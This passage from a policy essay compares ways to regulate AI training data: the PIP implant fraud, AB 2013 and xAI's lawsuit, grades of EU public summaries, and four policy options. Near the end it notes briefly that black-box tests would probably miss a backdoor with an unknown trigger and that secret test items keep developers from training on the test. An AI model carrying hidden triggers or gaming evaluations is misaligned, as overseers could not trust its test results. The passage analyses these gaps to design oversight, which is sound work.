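A process certificate is much weaker protection against a company that cheats. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified its quality system. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices. EU law now requires unannounced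 visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years. The equivalent for training data would be an unannounced request for a random sample of the data a developer had used in the previous month.

### Who writes the criteria

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has opened an inquiry into who writes Europe's AI standards. The AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, and a technical committee is working out what that means in practice. Its interpretation will affect people who apply for jobs and loans.

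National standards bodies vote on standards, but the experts who draft them mostly come from organisations that can afford to send them. An expert who spends one day a week on a standard for two years contributes about 90 working days, which a large technology company can easily spare but a patients' group with three staff probably cannot. Even if every expert is honest, the committee will hear more about what a rule would cost developers than about how a bad dataset would harm patients.

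Companies can reply that they know how people collect and label data, and that a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. That is a good reason to include them, but not to let them outnumber everyone else. Public money for other participants would help, as would publishing the reasons for each threshold.

Giving the decision to an elected legislature would not necessarily reduce companies' influence. California's data transparency law, AB 2013, at first required developers to publish "a description" of their training data. Shen and colleagues recount that legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after objections about trade secrets and feasibility. Later amendments let developers give the size of a dataset as a range and limited the law to generative AI. Companies influenced the standard in public, so their changes could at least be traced.

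### The precedent of nutrition labels

Supporters of data transparency often compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues examined how well the United States had enforced those labels, drawing on a 2015 study by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. The FDA tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

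Measuring vitamin C is a routine laboratory test, and both agencies employ many scientists. Checking a claim about trillions of words is harder, and Shen and colleagues expect most agencies to have few people who could do it. The 48% figure shows that a familiar, compulsory label can be wrong very often, but it is over 30 years old and concerns only two vitamins, so it is not an estimate of how many data summaries are false.

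Lawsuits between competitors have partly filled gaps in the enforcement of food labeling rules. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, alleging that the label on one of its drinks misled consumers about how little pomegranate juice it contained, while the Federal Trade Commission investigated POM's own health claims. AI developers could sue each other in the same way, but they would first need evidence about their rivals' secret training data.

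Labels can also become less informative when companies face a penalty only for leaving something out. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. An AI developer can similarly protect itself by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted or personal material, whatever the data contains. A photographer who wants to know whether a model was trained on her pictures would learn almost nothing from that statement.

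### California's AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary covering 12 topics before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. The topics include the sources of the data, its size, and whether it contains personal information or material under copyright. The law also covers systems released since 2022 and has no exemption for small companies, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

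OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published documents about their training data. According to Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's is short and general, and Google's covers products from Search to YouTube in one brief statement. Anthropic's is the most detailed. None is specific enough for people to tell whether a developer used their work or personal information.

California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and no penalty. The state's attorney general can probably enforce it under the general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they can't collect the civil penalty. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. A developer that had trained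 on pirated books might reasonably choose to risk the penalty for a vague summary rather than give the authors evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a passage quoted by Simpson in *xAI v. Bonta*, and that California is forcing it to speak. It also considers the law too vague. California's attorney general replies that facts that help consumers choose between products are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). American courts generally allow governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech.

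In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that he applied a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for factual disclosures, and warned that xAI might still win. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to his refusal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force, and no court has made a final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

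Outside groups have also sided with California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs more information about systems that shape what people read, and that xAI has not shown an undue burden. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers told the court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its data.

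Confidential inspection would avoid some of xAI's objections, but a law that made developers print the verdict on their products might still be hard to defend in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts, such as the sources of data, and to be wary of requiring judgements, such as assessments of bias.

### Europe's public summaries

The EU imposes a similar duty, with much stronger enforcement. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data using an official template. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU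 AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 questions to grade how clear, complete and usable these summaries are. When they searched for summaries in January 2026, they found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that was not labelled as an official summary.

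| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash, a Polish project | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In its document, Microsoft responds to the template's question about data collected from the web by stating that it follows the law on personal information, which does not answer the question.

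By August 7, five days after enforcement began, researchers had found 39 summaries, including some from the largest developers. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives 38 of them preliminary grades, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes models from IBM and Google among those whose summaries appear to be missing.

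Approaching enforcement probably persuaded some companies to publish, but it did not make the documents good. The researchers may also have become better at finding them. Companies had already been getting more secretive. They averaged 40 out of 100 on an index of AI developers' transparency in 2025, well below the year before, according to Stanford Report (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that they did especially badly on disclosing how they acquire data and what it contains.

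The grades for the EU summaries measure what developers wrote, and the graders could not compare it with the data. A developer that filled in every box with plausible but false information might get an A, and only an inspector with access to the records could detect this. At the end of August, the AI Office reportedly sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but according to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026), they concerned security practices, not training data.

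### Four policies compared

A government that wants better training data could require a general certificate, offer a voluntary label, require developers to keep records for inspectors, or certify finished AI systems.

| Policy | Main benefit | Main cost | Risk of false assurance | Burden on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory general certificate | Covers careless developers as well as careful ones | Inspecting every version of every dataset | High, since users may read it as proof of safety | High |
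| Voluntary label | Helps buyers find good data | Inspections for those who apply | Moderate | Low, unless large buyers insist on it |
| Compulsory records | Lets inspectors trace faults and test claims | Keeping records and hiring skilled inspectors | Low, if there is no public mark | Moderate |
| Certified systems | Tests what users actually receive | Writing and renewing expert tests for each use | Moderate, since tests miss rare faults | High in the fields covered |

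The case for a **compulsory general certificate** is that people harmed by a model usually had no say in buying it, and careless developers will not volunteer for inspection. China comes closest to this policy by requiring companies to file assessments before offering certain services. OpenAI and Google have proposed controls on models and their uses, not a certificate for data. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked in 2023 for comments on how to hold AI developers to account, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models. Google preferred that existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, with technical advice from a central agency.

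A compulsory certificate would be expensive for small developers because the required sample hardly depends on the size of the dataset. If an inspection costs €40,000, it adds 10% to the budget of a developer that spends €400,000 on a model, and 0.004% to the budget of one that spends €1 billion. A government could subsidise small developers or exempt them, but poisoned or illegal data is just as harmful in a small company's model. The certificate would also give officials a say over content, and it could not establish that a model is safe. Food inspections don't guarantee safe meals either, but they are worth having because inspectors look for known hazards, such as salmonella, with tests that work. The closest equivalent for training data is a search for known abuse images, and a government can require that search without certifying anything else.

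Supporters of a **voluntary label** include South Korea's science ministry, which hopes to encourage trade in good data. The Certification Working Group, the expert group behind the Schwartz Reisman Institute's 2024 report, also sees certification as a way to establish trust, provided that independent bodies check the certifiers. The obvious objection is that sellers of bad data will not apply. This matters less if the label is cheap to get and buyers trust it, because they will become suspicious of any dataset without one. That works in a market where hospitals compare several sets of skin photographs, but it does little for a general language model, whose developer collects the data itself and never offers it for sale.

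Shen and colleagues make the best case for enforceable records, although their paper is about disclosure in general. They want one clearly responsible agency with enough money to do the work, penalties in proportion to the violation, and a standard format. A bill in the US House of Representatives would have the Federal Trade Commission set transparency requirements for training data, which would at least provide the responsible agency that AB 2013 lacks. Developers could keep the detailed records on their own premises and show them only to inspectors.

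Records are useless if nobody inspects them, which the history of food labels suggests could easily happen. Suppose a developer saves €1 million by falsifying its records, and inspectors examine one developer in 20 each year. The expected fine exceeds the saving only if the fine is over €20 million. The EU's maximum would be enough for a company with €10 billion in turnover, but not for one with €100 million, whose limit is €15 million. Inspectors would therefore have to examine smaller companies more often, or act on complaints from employees and data suppliers. A fine of $2,500 would deter almost nobody unless courts counted a great many violations.

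Small developers may find record-keeping less of a burden than they fear. Four of the first five European documents came from smaller developers and open projects, and these scored far better than Microsoft's. This was partly because they had less to hide. Bria, for instance, trained only on licensed data. The gap still suggests that secrecy, rather than a shortage of staff, explains much of the big companies' poor performance.

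*Powering LLM Regulation through Data* (Pasfield, 2025) proposes certifying finished systems for one use at a time. To certify a mental health chatbot, experts would write realistic messages from users, good answers to them and a scoring guide. The certifier would publish some of these as examples and keep the rest secret so that developers could not train on the test. Experts would grade the chatbot's answers at first, and software could later do much of the grading with some human review. The certificate would need renewal after a fixed time or a significant change to the system. Pasfield likens regulating models by the amount of computing used in training to approving a drug by looking only at its ingredients, a comparison that fits certifying training data at least as well.

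The NTIA's 2024 report also favoured independent evaluation of high-risk systems. Testing the finished system covers the instructions, retrieved documents and later training that a data inspector never sees. But if a chatbot gives no bad answers to 500 secret questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. With a million conversations a month, that would be up to 6,000 bad ones, and more if real users ask different questions from the experts. The tests would probably also miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. They are expensive, and Pasfield accepts that certifiers would have to focus on the most important uses.

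Records and system tests compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. If a certified mental health chatbot starts giving dangerous advice, investigators cannot learn why from the test, but they may be able to use the records to trace the problem to a bad batch of training examples and find other products that used it. With both in place, a compulsory general certificate would mainly add a public verdict on the data before anyone uses the model. That verdict would be expensive to keep current and easy to mistake for a guarantee, so it is probably not worth having. A certificate for a dataset with one stated use, such as the skin photographs, is much easier to justify, because a buyer can act on it and a dermatologist can check it.
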